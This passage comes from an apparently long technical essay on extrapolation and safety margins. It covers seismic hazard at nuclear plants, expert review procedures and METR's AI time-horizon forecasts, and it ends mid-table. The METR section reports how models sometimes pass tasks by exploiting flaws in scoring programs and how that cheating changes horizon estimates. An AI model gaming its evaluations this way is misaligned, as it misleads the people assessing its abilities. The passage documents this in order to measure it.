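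Mäntyniemi and colleagues describe a 2005 dispute over designing for the mean. Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer objected that the mean is unstable at very low probabilities. They also argued that the weights express confidence in the models and are not true probabilities, which undermines the case for averaging. Robin McGuire and colleagues replied that an implausible model should get a low weight or be left out, and that the median would not reflect it. They also pointed out that the median depends on which uncertainties the analyst calls epistemic. Moving some uncertainty from the rival models into the scatter raises the median curve at high levels of shaking, but the mean curve stays the same if the total uncertainty does.

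The mean curve is better for decisions about risk, because the expected number of failures depends on the average probability. But a reviewer should see the percentiles beside it and know which models dominate it. The choice of curve matters less than the choice of probability. Finland takes its design shaking from the median curve at 1 in 100,000 a year, while Belgium and Switzerland use the mean curve at 1 in 10,000. With a steepness of 2, a tenfold lower probability multiplies the shaking by 3.2, compared with a typical factor of 1.2 between median and mean. For the same set of hazard curves, the Finnish rule would therefore usually be stricter.

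### How margins compound

Analysts often set several inputs to conservative values and multiply the results. Suppose an output is the product of independent lognormal inputs with equal spread, and the analyst sets each one at its 95th percentile, 1.645 standard deviations above its median. With n inputs, the logarithm of the output rises by n·1.645 of these standard deviations, but its own standard deviation is only √n times as large. The output therefore lies 1.645·√n standard deviations above its median:

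| Inputs at their 95th percentile | Percentile of the product | Chance of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 99th | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 99.8th | 1 in 460 |
| 5 | 99.99th | 1 in 8,500 |
| 10 | 99.99999th | 1 in 10 million |

If five independent inputs, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, are all set at their 95th percentiles, their product is 61 times the median. The true 95th percentile of the product is only 6.3 times the median, which corresponds to setting each input at its 77th percentile. Positive correlation between the inputs reduces this gap. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, setting all five inputs at their 95th percentiles puts the product at about its 98th, and if all five always move together, the product is at its 95th.

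In a simpler case from the Safety Directors Forum, three inputs that are each ten times too high make the estimated radiation dose 1,000 times too high. One nuclear operator found that its worst-case doses were about 200 times its best estimates. When it reviewed the best estimates, it found that they were already conservative enough to use as the conservative values.

The guide cites a rule of thumb that using the mean for nearly all inputs and a bounding value for one or two gives roughly the true 95th percentile. If the bounding value is the input's own 95th percentile, the five-input example gives 3.8 times the median with one bounding value and 7.5 times with two, both reasonably close to the true 6.3.

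### Stated uncertainty or hidden margins

Results like these are the main argument for using best estimates and stating their uncertainty. American regulators have accepted this approach for reactor accidents since 1989, as an alternative to using conservative inputs throughout. It shows the size of the margin and helps analysts see which risks are largest. If some estimates are far more conservative than others, money and attention may go to the wrong risks.

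Excessive margins can also create new hazards. The Safety Directors Forum describes a tank of radioactive liquid that heats itself. Its designers provided four cooling coils, enough for the hottest liquid they expected. The tank got too cold in operation, so the operators took two coils out of use. A later safety review found that an unused coil could leak and fill with the liquid, which would then flow outside the shielding when someone reopened the coil. Nobody received an unusual dose, but the spare cooling had made the fault possible.

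One argument for keeping uncounted margins is that they protect against errors the analysis leaves out. In July 2007, a magnitude 6.6 earthquake shook the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant in Japan far harder than its designers had allowed for. According to Mäntyniemi and colleagues, the plant's units performed well, although all seven reactors stayed shut for an extended period. If the designers had trimmed every margin to match the known uncertainties, the plant might have been weaker. But the investigation afterwards concluded that other plants would not necessarily perform as well under the same shaking, so uncounted margin at one plant is weak evidence of margin at another.

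Analysts can state their uncertainty without giving up the margin. If the dose limit is 20 mSv, one report might give a dose of 19 mSv with tenfold conservatism hidden in the calculation, while another gives 1.9 mSv and states the tenfold margin. Both describe the same plant, but the second lets a later engineer see how much of the margin a modification would use up. Analysts can then state an allowance for omissions as a separate safety factor and give a reason for its size.

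Yu and colleagues show how much the result can depend on the approach. The usual limit on fuel temperature after this kind of pipe break is 1,200 °C, but they used 600 °C because their simulation was too coarse to find local hot spots. With only the low-pressure pumps available, five of the 59 runs passed 600 °C, so the design failed the usual test. In a second set of 72 runs, weighted by probability, they estimated an 83% chance of staying below the limit. They estimated the chance of having only those pumps at 0.12%, which made the overall chance of staying below 600 °C 99.98%. That figure depends almost entirely on the 0.12%, which comes from estimates of pump reliability that can't be checked with the temperature simulation.

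### The direction of a bias

An assumption can be conservative for one output and unsafe for another. In the tank example, assuming the hottest liquid protected against overheating but led to overcooling. The IAEA therefore advises analysts to choose conservative inputs separately for each safety criterion. It also warns that conservative assumptions can cancel each other out or stop being conservative partway through an accident.

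Earthquake hazard has a similar trap. In Baker's example, Fault A produces a magnitude 6.5 earthquake once a century. Suppose a cautious analyst raises the magnitude to 6.7. The median shaking at the site rises by 19%, but if the earthquakes still have to add up to the known plate motion, they can happen only half as often:

| Level of shaking | Yearly rate, magnitude 6.5 every 100 years | Yearly rate, magnitude 6.7 every 200 years |
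|---|---|---|
| 0.376 g | 0.0050 | 0.0031 |
| 1 g | 0.00043 | 0.00039 |
| 3 g | 1.3 in a million | 2.1 in a million |

The larger magnitude raises the hazard at 3 g but lowers it at the two levels that matter for most buildings. The analyst can learn this only by running the calculation with each magnitude, and the IAEA recommends such sensitivity tests for every criterion.

Whether a forecast of training loss is conservative depends on what it is used for. A developer setting a budget should assume that loss falls slowly with compute, since the model will then need more compute to reach its target. Someone judging how soon a model could become dangerous should assume that loss falls quickly.

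A model that over-predicts throughout its calibration range can also under-predict outside it, so Crater's reputation as conservative was not evidence that it would be conservative for a much larger piece of foam. Suppose y is proportional to x, but a model uses an exponent of 0.8 and predicts three times the true value at x = 1. At x = 100, the upper end of the data, it still predicts 1.2 times the true value, so it has over-predicted in every test. At x = 10,000 it predicts less than half the true value. A reviewer can check for this by plotting the ratio of predicted to observed values against size. In this example the ratio falls steadily from 3 to 1.2 within the data, and the trend, if extended, falls below 1 at about x = 240.

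### Cliff-edge effects

A margin on the load offers little protection if a slightly larger load causes a disaster. The IAEA defines a cliff-edge effect as an abrupt change to a severely abnormal state after a small change in a parameter or input. For example, a tsunami slightly higher than a protective wall can flood everything behind it, whereas an earthquake slightly stronger than a building's design level usually does only a little more damage.

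The accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on 11 March 2011 involved both earthquake shaking and a tsunami. Reactors across north-eastern Japan shut down automatically when the Tohoku earthquake struck, and Mäntyniemi and colleagues report that the shaking did no significant damage to equipment important for safety. But reactor fuel still produces heat after a shutdown and needs cooling. The tsunami stopped the cooling systems of three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, and their cores melted. A seismic hazard study covers only shaking, so making it more conservative would not have protected the plant from the tsunami.

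The probability of failure depends on how far beyond the design level the load must go before the plant fails. Suppose a load exceeds its design level once in 10,000 years, and its hazard curve has a steepness of 2. A plant that fails as soon as the load passes the design level fails once in 10,000 years, while one that keeps working up to twice that level fails once in 40,000 years. Both plants meet the same design rule. The analyst therefore needs to know how the plant behaves beyond the design level, which can't be learned by comparing the load with the design value.

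The IAEA revised its requirements after the accident. According to course slides from Tokai University (2025), its safety assessment standard now includes margins to withstand external events and avoid cliff-edge effects. The standard also covers several facilities at one site, shared resources and human factors during an accident. According to a second set of slides from Tokai University (2025), the plant design standard now puts more emphasis on independent layers of protection, so that the failure of one does not disable the next.

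Designers must also consider accidents beyond the design basis, known as design extension conditions. For earthquakes, Finnish guidance suggests either shaking with an annual probability of 1 in 10 million or about twice the design acceleration. These options can differ greatly. The design level has an annual probability of 1 in 100,000. With a steepness of 3, shaking that is a hundred times less likely has 4.6 times the design acceleration, while twice the design acceleration has an annual probability of about 1 in 800,000. The two options would give the same acceleration only if the steepness were about 6.6. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas found values of 1.5 to 3.5, but only for probabilities down to 1 in 100,000, and the curve may be steeper at lower probabilities.

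### What to ask about a margin

A reviewer should ask who chose each margin and which error it covers. The Safety Directors Forum distinguishes margins for uncertainty from margins for convenience, such as treating every radioactive source in a store as if it were the strongest one. An analyst can remove a margin for convenience by calculating in more detail, but removing a margin for uncertainty requires evidence that the uncertainty is smaller than people thought. If nobody records which kind each margin is, someone may later remove the wrong one.

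An analyst can also count the same uncertainty twice. In the earlier Yucca Mountain example, residual variability of 0.57 and disagreement of 0.5 between the experts' medians combined to a standard deviation of 0.76. The analyst could include the disagreement by widening the scatter to 0.76 or by averaging over the experts' models. Doing both raises the standard deviation to 0.91 and the chance of shaking more than three standard deviations of the original scatter above the central median from 1.2% to 3%. Adding a safety factor because the experts disagreed would count the disagreement a third time.

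Margins are most at risk after a bad result. The Safety Directors Forum advises analysts to look intensively for unnecessary conservatism when a dose is just above a threshold, for example between 20 and 40 mSv, as long as enough remains to cover the uncertainty. This can be sensible in a single case, but analysts who search only after a failure will find excess margins in designs that failed and overlook missing ones in designs that passed. A reviewer should ask for an equally careful search for optimistic assumptions, in designs that passed as well as those that failed.

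The guide also describes an author who learned that a facility had had two fires in ten years, argued that new precautions would prevent any more, and then assumed a rate of one fire in 10,000 years, 2,000 times lower than the recorded rate. The argument didn't cover fires from other causes. If analysts write down each margin and its purpose before they run the calculation, a reviewer can check whether anyone later removed a margin without new evidence.

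## How an extrapolation is tested and reviewed

A held-out test compares a prediction with observations that the analyst kept out of the fit. A pass is stronger evidence for an extrapolation if those observations lie far from the fitted ones and the analyst didn't know them when choosing the formula. Some events are too rare for this test, so engineers look for physical traces of past events or have other experts review the model.

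### From random hold-outs to registered predictions

The easiest test sets aside a random tenth or fifth of the data. Most of the withheld cases then lie among the fitted ones, so the test measures interpolation. In the earlier example, the straight line that ignored the floor in training loss would pass this test because it is only about 1.3% too high in the middle of the hundredfold range of compute. After a further ten-thousandfold increase in compute, the line is 20% too low. A random split is even easier to pass if related records, such as recordings of one earthquake or paraphrases of one request, land on both sides of it.

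Holding out the largest cases tests extrapolation. If the analyst fits the same kind of line to the first tenfold increase in compute and predicts the loss at the end of the second, the prediction is 2.5% too low. The error is small but in the same direction as the later failure, and repeating the test with several cut-offs can show whether it grows with the distance extrapolated. Passing the test supports extrapolating further by about the same ratio. Someone who needs a forecast at 100 times the largest run would therefore need to hold out the top two powers of ten in compute, which is impossible if the data cover only two.

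A withheld case no longer tests the formula once the analyst has used it to choose that formula. If ten wrong formulas each have an independent 20% chance of passing the test by luck, there is an 89% chance that at least one will pass.

In a hindcast, the analyst fits the relation to the data available at an earlier date and predicts what has happened since, as the next section does for AI time horizons. This can catch changes over time, such as new levees on a river, that a split by size misses. But the analyst already knows how things turned out, which can influence the choice of formula or starting date, even unintentionally.

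The strongest test is a prediction that the forecaster registers before the event, in a dated record that other people can check. The forecaster has to state the quantity, the range and what would count as a failure. In 1985, William Bakun and Allan Lindh of the US Geological Survey used six past earthquakes at Parkfield in California, about 22 years apart on average, to predict another of about magnitude 6, with a probability of about 95% that it would happen by 1993. It happened in 2004, which was clearly a failure of the prediction because they had published the dates.

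Passing a test is stronger evidence for a forecast if a wrong forecast would probably have failed. Suppose a forecaster registers 80% prediction intervals for five independent events. If each interval really has an 80% chance of containing its outcome, all five outcomes fall inside 33% of the time. If the chance is really only 50%, that happens 3% of the time. Five forecasts from one fitted curve provide less evidence than five independent ones, because an error in the curve affects them all.

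### A forecast that succeeded in particle physics

Collisions in a particle accelerator produce narrow sprays of particles called jets. Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026), in *Predict before you train*, trained models to sort simulated jets into 210 categories. The models are transformers, the same general design as most language models. The team fitted the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to 136 points from small training runs, with compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. They then trained five models with larger budgets:

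| Parameters | Compute, relative to largest budget in the fit | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 4.5 | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 10 | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 19 | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 36 | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 113 | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | −0.22% |

This is a strong result for an extrapolation that long. Within the limits the team set for the small runs, the lowest loss the formula gives is about 0.84. A forecaster who assumed no improvement beyond that would have missed the five measured losses by 6% to 10%. The team says it fitted the formula before training the large models, but does not report registering the predictions with anyone outside the team.

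The errors look larger when compared with the differences in loss between the models. Measured loss falls by only 3.5% from the smallest of the five models to the largest, and the biggest error is about a fifth of that fall. The 16-million-parameter model's measured loss is what the formula predicts for a model with about 10 million parameters trained on the same data.

The extrapolation also went less far in data than in compute. All five large models processed 3 billion jets, three times the limit for the small runs, and the data term makes up about 95% of each predicted loss. The small runs used each jet at most once, while the large runs went through the collection about 2.8 times. A model may learn less from a repeated jet than from a new one, which would raise the loss. But the team measured loss on the training jets, and a model may have a lower loss on jets it has already trained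 on. These effects could partly cancel, and the experiment can't separate them.

The test doesn't validate much longer extrapolations, because it could not determine the floor. Uslu and colleagues found that any floor from 0 to about 0.2 fits the small runs almost equally well. If two curves for the data term, one with no floor and one with a floor of 0.2, agree at 10 million and 1 billion jets, they differ by only 0.3% at the 3 billion jets in the test. That is less than the largest error in the table. At 3 trillion jets, they differ by 6%.

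Other quantities from the same fit need separate tests. The formula puts the best model size for the whole collection at or below 100,000 parameters, which is smaller than any model the team trained, so results from the five large models don't test that claim. Lower loss generally went with better results on two practical tasks, but the relation was looser for individual models. When the task was to identify jets produced by top quarks, the 35-million-parameter model had a lower training loss than the 16-million-parameter one but rejected slightly fewer of the other jets. Uslu and colleagues advise checking this relation again for each new task and repeating the forecast test for each family of models.

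### Balanced rocks as evidence of past shaking

Earthquake shaking that comes once in thousands of years is too rare to test by registering a prediction and waiting for the result. A precariously balanced rock can serve as a crude record of shaking over that long a period. It is a boulder on a narrow base, usually left standing when the soil and weaker rock around it wore away. If it is still upright, no earthquake since it reached its present shape has shaken it hard enough to knock it over.

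Draw a line from the edge over which the rock would tip to its centre of mass, and call the angle between that line and the vertical α. The rock starts to tip when the horizontal acceleration exceeds

g · tan α

For an angle of 21 degrees, this is 0.38 g. A short pulse may only make the rock sway, so toppling it takes stronger or longer shaking. Researchers estimate how much by measuring the rock's shape, pulling on it, or simulating its motion in many recorded earthquakes. The result is a fragility curve, which gives the chance of toppling at each level of shaking. The chance that the rock survives T years is then

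e^(−T × Σ (yearly rate of shaking at each level × chance that it topples the rock))

Suppose that a rock at Baker's two-fault site always topples above 0.5 g and never below. The hazard curve there gives a rate of 0.0043 a year for shaking above 0.5 g, so the rock has a 1.4% chance of surviving 1,000 years. If it has stood for 5,000 years, the rate would have to be about one-seventh of that for the rock to have even a 5% chance of surviving. The rock's age matters as much as its strength. If it reached its present shape only 300 years ago, its chance of surviving is 28%, so its survival gives little reason to doubt the curve.

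Geologists estimate the age by measuring isotopes such as beryllium-10, which cosmic rays produce in rock near the surface. Rock that has been exposed longer contains more of the isotope.

In the 1990s, James Brune of the University of Nevada and his colleagues began surveying precariously balanced rocks in California and Nevada, and in several places they found some that should have fallen if the hazard estimates of the time were right. Brune and John Anderson proposed in 1999 that the mismatch came partly from how hazard studies use scatter. The scatter in a ground-motion model comes from many sites, but a hazard study applies all of it to repeated earthquakes at one site, where the ground stays the same. If the scatter at one site were 0.45 instead of 0.57, with the same median, shaking from Baker's Fault A would exceed 1 g about a third as often. An engineer who doesn't know the site's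 own median has to add the difference back as epistemic uncertainty.

Balanced rocks have changed estimates for nuclear sites other than Yucca Mountain. Anna Rood and colleagues (2020) used rocks near the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California to test the branches of a hazard model. At an annual probability of 1 in 10,000, this evidence lowered the mean estimate of shaking by about a quarter and roughly halved its uncertainty range.

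The main objection is that the rock could have been much sturdier for most of the time since its surface was exposed. Isotopes date that exposure, but the base may have kept eroding afterward. The rock's contact with the ground is also partly hidden, and a small error in the contact's shape can change the estimated strength considerably. Dating several parts of the rock and its pedestal helps reconstruct when the soil fell away, but it can't recover every earlier shape.

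Critics also worry about selection, since surveyors look for rocks that are still standing. If a hundred rocks each had an independent 1.4% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survived would be 76%. But rocks near each other experience the same earthquakes, so they are more likely to fall together than this calculation assumes. A group of fragile rocks is therefore much better evidence than a single rock, and surveyors should also record places where similar rocks have fallen.

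Even if its age and fragility curve are known exactly, a standing rock provides only an upper limit on past shaking. As with the intact cavities at Yucca Mountain, that limit is weak for shaking expected much less often than once in the rock's lifetime. The limit also applies to the hard ground under the rock, so an engineer has to adjust it for a building on soil.

### The American procedure for nuclear sites

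When no direct test can settle how large the hazard is, regulators rely partly on how experts reached their estimate. After two large American studies in the 1980s produced conflicting estimates of the mean seismic hazard at nuclear sites, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and an industry research institute sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to design a procedure for using expert judgement. The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, published in 2018, contains the current guidance.

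The procedure separates evaluating the evidence from building the model. In the evaluation phase, a team gathers all the data, models and methods that could be relevant to the site. Specialists present their data, and proponents of rival models defend their models in debate with each other. The team members must judge these models impartially, including any they developed.

In the integration phase, the same team builds a model of the hazard. The team can combine published models, weight them differently or develop new ones. It aims to capture the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The centre is the best estimate, the range is the distance between the lowest and highest defensible values, and the body is how probability is distributed between them. Suppose three published models give median shaking of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50 g for an earthquake. The team might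 keep 0.45 g as the centre but widen the range to 0.30–0.65 g because all three models depend on the same few records.

The NRC tells teams to leave out models they consider indefensible instead of giving them a small weight to appear inclusive. A single model with a small weight can dominate the mean hazard at low probabilities, as the earlier example of ten models showed.

The four levels of study have the same aim and basic requirements, but higher levels involve more people and more interaction between them. A Level 1 study has the smallest team and can be used to check whether new evidence has made an older study out of date. A Level 3 study has larger teams and three workshops, which cover the data, the rival models and the preliminary results. A Level 4 study gives comparable assurance but is organised around individual experts and a facilitator. After the Fukushima accident, the NRC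 asked the operators of American nuclear power reactors to reassess their seismic hazard, and the operators used Level 3 studies to do so.

A separate panel of experts reviews the work as it proceeds. This participatory review lets the panel point out a missing data set before the team builds a model without it. At the third workshop, the panel questions the team directly about its preliminary model. At the end, the panel writes a closure letter stating whether the team considered the relevant evidence, justified its choices and captured the intended range. The documentation must also be detailed enough for an outsider to reproduce the calculation.

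The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can prove that a team has captured the right range, so confidence in the range comes from the process and the panel's approval. The procedure is useful for finding omissions and unsupported choices, but the panel's closure letter is a different kind of evidence from a successful prediction.

### The review of the 2023 rupture forecast

An earthquake rupture forecast gives the yearly rate of every damaging earthquake that a region could produce. *The USGS 2023 Conterminous U.S. Time-Independent Earthquake Rupture Forecast*, by Field, Milner and colleagues, describes the US Geological Survey's forecast for the 48 contiguous states, which engineers use in building codes. A 19-member participatory panel followed the forecast's development through eight open briefings, with a closed session after each.

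In *Panel Review of the USGS 2023 Conterminous U.S. Time-Independent Earthquake Rupture Forecast*, Jordan, Anderson and colleagues (2023) report that the panel also checked the calculated hazard at important locations. The panel recommended six changes for the western states and two for the Cascadia subduction zone off the Pacific Northwest, and the USGS adopted all eight. In some areas of low hazard, the new estimates differed from the old ones by more than 50%, mostly because of new faults, slip rates and earthquake records. The panel judged the main changes justified for shaking with a return period of 475 years or more.

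One change to the model concerned the relation between rupture area and magnitude. A seismologist on the project, Bruce Shaw, had already published a set of candidate relations. Field and colleagues then added another, M = log A + 4.3, to allow for larger slip in a rupture of a given length, and they cite the panel's report for the reasons. They also dropped the two-part relation of Hanks and Bakun, which the previous California forecast had used, because it gave unrealistically large slip in long ruptures. With the stiffness of rock that the forecast assumes, the relations give:

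| Relation | Magnitude at 5,000 km² | Average slip | Magnitude at 10,000 km² | Average slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log A + 4.1 | 7.8 | 3.7 m | 8.1 | 5.3 m |
| log A + 4.2 | 7.9 | 5.3 m | 8.2 | 7.5 m |
| log A + 4.3 (added) | 8.0 | 7.5 m | 8.3 | 10.5 m |
| Hanks and Bakun (dropped) | 8.0 | 7.5 m | 8.4 | 15 m |

The added relation still allows a magnitude 8.0 at 5,000 km² but avoids the steep rise in slip at larger areas. It is one of six equally weighted combinations of magnitude and slip relations, so it widens the range more than it shifts the average. It can raise or lower the hazard, because larger ruptures on a fault with a fixed slip rate must also be less frequent.

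The review also exposed a problem with slip rates. Five models estimated how fast each fault moves, and a separate review team had recommended a weight for each model. Hazard maps then showed a mean far above the median in some places. On the King Range fault in California, the mean slip rate was 60 times the median, because one model with a weight of 0.1 gave a value 570 times the median.

Members of the participatory panel suggested a rule for replacing such outliers. The developers tried this but chose the simpler remedy of reducing that model's weight to 0.02 and a second model's from 0.2 to 0.08. The share of faults with a mean more than twice the median fell from 12% to 5%, but even a weight of 0.02 leaves the King Range mean at least 11 times the median. The developers also calculated hazard with the median slip rates and with the panel members' scheme, and found the results broadly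 consistent.

A panel can only advise the Survey, which makes the final decisions. *Panel review of Ground Motion Characterization Model in 2023 NSHM* (Stewart, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2023) notes that the Survey explains in print where it departed from the panel's advice on the ground-motion part of the 2023 hazard model. A later reviewer can then judge the reasons on both sides.

### Criticisms of structured expert review

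Cost is the most obvious drawback. The NRC says that time, complexity and expense increase most between Levels 2 and 3. But it argues that a thorough study is easier to defend and should stay valid for longer, and that an owner can often revise one part of it later with a smaller study. These benefits matter most when a delay or a flawed estimate would cost much more than the review. The NRC also warns that following the procedure doesn't guarantee that a regulator will accept the result.

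A larger group of experts may still share the same assumptions, as at Yucca Mountain, where no expert considered a cut-off for extreme shaking. Panels also draw on a small field, and Norman Abrahamson, John Anderson and Kenneth Campbell sat on both of the Survey's 2023 panels. Their experience is useful, but approval from both panels is not fully independent evidence. The NRC's remedies are to invite authors of controversial models to the workshops and to record possible conflicts of interest. These remedies work only if someone in the field has already questioned the shared assumption.

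Shared data cause a similar problem. Douglas describes how the Survey's 2014 model used five ground-motion models whose developers had worked with similar records and consulted one another. The Survey thought their agreement understated the uncertainty, so it added a higher and a lower version of each model. The versions differ from the original by a factor of

e^(0.4·√(n/N))

Here N is the number of earthquakes in a given range of magnitude and distance, and n is the number in the range for large earthquakes close to the site. That range generally has the fewest records, and its factor is about 1.5. A range with four times as many earthquakes has a factor of 1.22. Douglas considers it reasonable to tie the uncertainty to the number of earthquakes but says the starting value of 0.4 seems arbitrary.

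Site studies by experts tend to report more uncertainty than regional models. For the Mühleberg nuclear plant in Switzerland, Douglas infers the standard deviation between the medians of rival models from two sources. It is 0.18 (a factor of 1.2) in a European hazard model and 0.41 (a factor of 1.5) in the PEGASOS study. The wider estimate is more plausible for a region with few strong earthquakes on record, but this comparison doesn't show that it is wide enough.

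Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number seen earlier. Field and colleagues acknowledge that their previous California model may have had this problem, because they kept it as close to its predecessor as the data allowed. For the 2023 model they tried a wider range of assumptions about how earthquake rates fall with magnitude. The NRC suggests hiding the absolute level of shaking in early results by dividing it by a reference value. Experts can then see which assumptions matter without knowing whether the hazard is above or below an existing design level. It also advises teams not to write up preliminary models in detail, since people become reluctant to change something they have spent weeks documenting.

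These precautions can conflict with the need to check results. The Survey's developers found the slip-rate outliers by looking at hazard maps and then changed the weights. They had a technical reason, but changing weights after seeing the hazard makes it easier to steer a model towards an expected answer. A reviewer should ask for the results with the old and new weights, and for a reason for the change that would apply equally if the outliers had lowered the hazard.

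The most serious limitation is that a carefully reviewed model can still disagree with observations. In *Testing Characteristic Magnitude Distributions in Modern PSHA Models*, Page, Milner and Field compared the 2023 forecast with 93 years of earthquakes in the western United States. In some regions, the forecast has more large earthquakes than the Gutenberg–Richter law would give if extended from the small ones. The observed magnitudes there fell outside the forecast's confidence bounds, with fewer large earthquakes than predicted.

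This comparison was retrospective, and 93 years is too short to determine the long-term rate of the largest earthquakes. But Milner and Field had helped build the forecast, so the test probably wasn't designed to make the model look bad. Page and colleagues conclude that modellers need to reconsider how they combine short earthquake records with geological evidence covering much longer periods.

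## A review of forecasts based on AI time horizons

Forecasters of AI progress can check their predictions within months, because developers keep releasing new models. Many of these forecasts start from METR's chart of time horizons, which measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model works for two hours. AI systems usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

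### The two fits

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. A model attempts each task several times (six in recent evaluations), and an automatic scorer marks each run as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve to the model's results:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person time t. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The constant b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 320 minutes and b = 0.8, a model succeeds on 87% of half-hour tasks and 29% of 16-hour tasks.

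For the second fit, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and draws a straight line:

log₂ h = c + d/T

where d is the release date in days, c is a constant and T is the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

The points in the second fit are results of the first, so an error in the success curves carries over to the trend. A forecast can also extrapolate both fits, the first to a horizon longer than nearly all the tasks and the second to a future date.

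METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic trends for models up to March 2025 and found that the exponential trend fitted much better than the other two. It rejects an S-shaped trend, which would level off, because growth has shown no sign of slowing and the early part of such a curve is compatible with very different ceilings. That is a good reason not to fit a ceiling, but it also means that the data can't show when a slowdown would begin.

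### Few long tasks, and fewer measured times

Time Horizon 1.1, the suite METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) reported that 31 of them take a person 8 hours or longer, up from 14 in the previous suite. Only 5 take 16 hours or longer. Solving four out of five tasks is compatible with either a 50% or an 80% chance of success on each. If the tasks are independent, a model with a 50% chance solves at least four of them 19% of the time, while a model with an 80% chance does so 74% of the time.

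Repeated runs of a model on the same task add little information. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent and the fitted success rates were right. The 228 tasks also belong to 79 families of related tasks, which further reduces the effective sample size.

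The human times are uncertain too. For most tasks, METR hires professionals to make typically about four attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For 29% of the tasks, these measurements were missing or unusable, so METR used an expert's estimate instead. Estimates are most common among long tasks, and METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or longer. If the estimates for long tasks were double the true times, the newest models' horizons would be up to twice as long as they should be. Older models' horizons depend on short tasks and would hardly change, so the error would make the trend too steep.

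The first fit therefore gives wide intervals for the best models. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the upper limit is 2.3 times the estimate, down from 4.4 times with the previous suite. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR put at about 12 hours. A model that solves almost every task could have a horizon slightly or far above the longest tasks, and more runs on the same suite won't show which. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated, and since May the chart has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

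*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, points out that a model can get a much longer horizon by solving a few of the longest tasks, through luck or overfitting. METR's own analysis also ranks the choice of tasks first among the sources of uncertainty. According to a summary of *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a METR note by Alexander Barry, reasonable changes to the statistical model mostly leave the results inside the published intervals. Switching from the old task suite to the new one shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

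### How METR counts cheating

A model can pass a task without doing the work, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR searches for such runs with keywords and language models, and several people then review the suspicious ones. They have to decide whether to count a cheating run as a failure, count it as a success or exclude it. Counting it as a failure gives the shortest time horizon, and counting it as a success gives the longest.

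In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. The highest estimate is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or more than 600 days of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. The two higher estimates are also well above the length of the longest tasks in the suite, about 30 hours, so they depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

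Which of the three treatments is best depends on the purpose. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for someone who wants to know how much useful work the model does. But a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so a reviewer concerned with dangerous capabilities shouldn't treat 11 hours as an upper limit. The reviewer should ask for all three figures and the share of runs affected at each task length.

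### Whether human time measures difficulty

METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with results from 26 models on the 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that can only rise and is the same for every model. In a second version, they also gave each task its own difficulty, let related tasks share part of that difficulty, and allowed for agreement between repeated runs.

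Both versions showed a nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

The new curves also predicted held-out tasks better. Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and tested the curves on each group after fitting them to the other four. They compared the new curves with a variant of METR's fit in which all models share one value of b, since this variant had beaten METR's original on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. Both new versions did better than the variant on all 12. Much of the gain came from six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new horizon estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest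 models, all the curves nearly coincide.

The disagreement with METR thus mainly concerns models from the period of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which has a horizon of about 4 minutes. But those models affect a trend that starts in 2023. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes, so the average doubling time between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 is 156 days. If GPT-4's horizon were really 8 minutes, the doubling time would be 185 days.

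Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that METR's horizons have grown exponentially. They found that the models' estimated abilities, which don't depend on converting difficulty into human time, match METR's horizons almost perfectly after rescaling. METR's chart may therefore measure ability well even where its units are misleading. But they see no reason for the relation between human time and difficulty to stay nearly straight for longer tasks. A task that takes a person a month of work could be only slightly harder than one that takes a week, or it could be far harder.

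### From 320 minutes to a work-month

Many forecasts ask when a model will reach a 50% horizon of 167 hours, about one month of human work. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in METR's table of January 2026. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(167 × 60/320) = 4.97

The same table gives three doubling times, depending on the first models in the fit:

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Time from 320 minutes to 167 hours | Date reached |
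|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 440 days | February 2027 |
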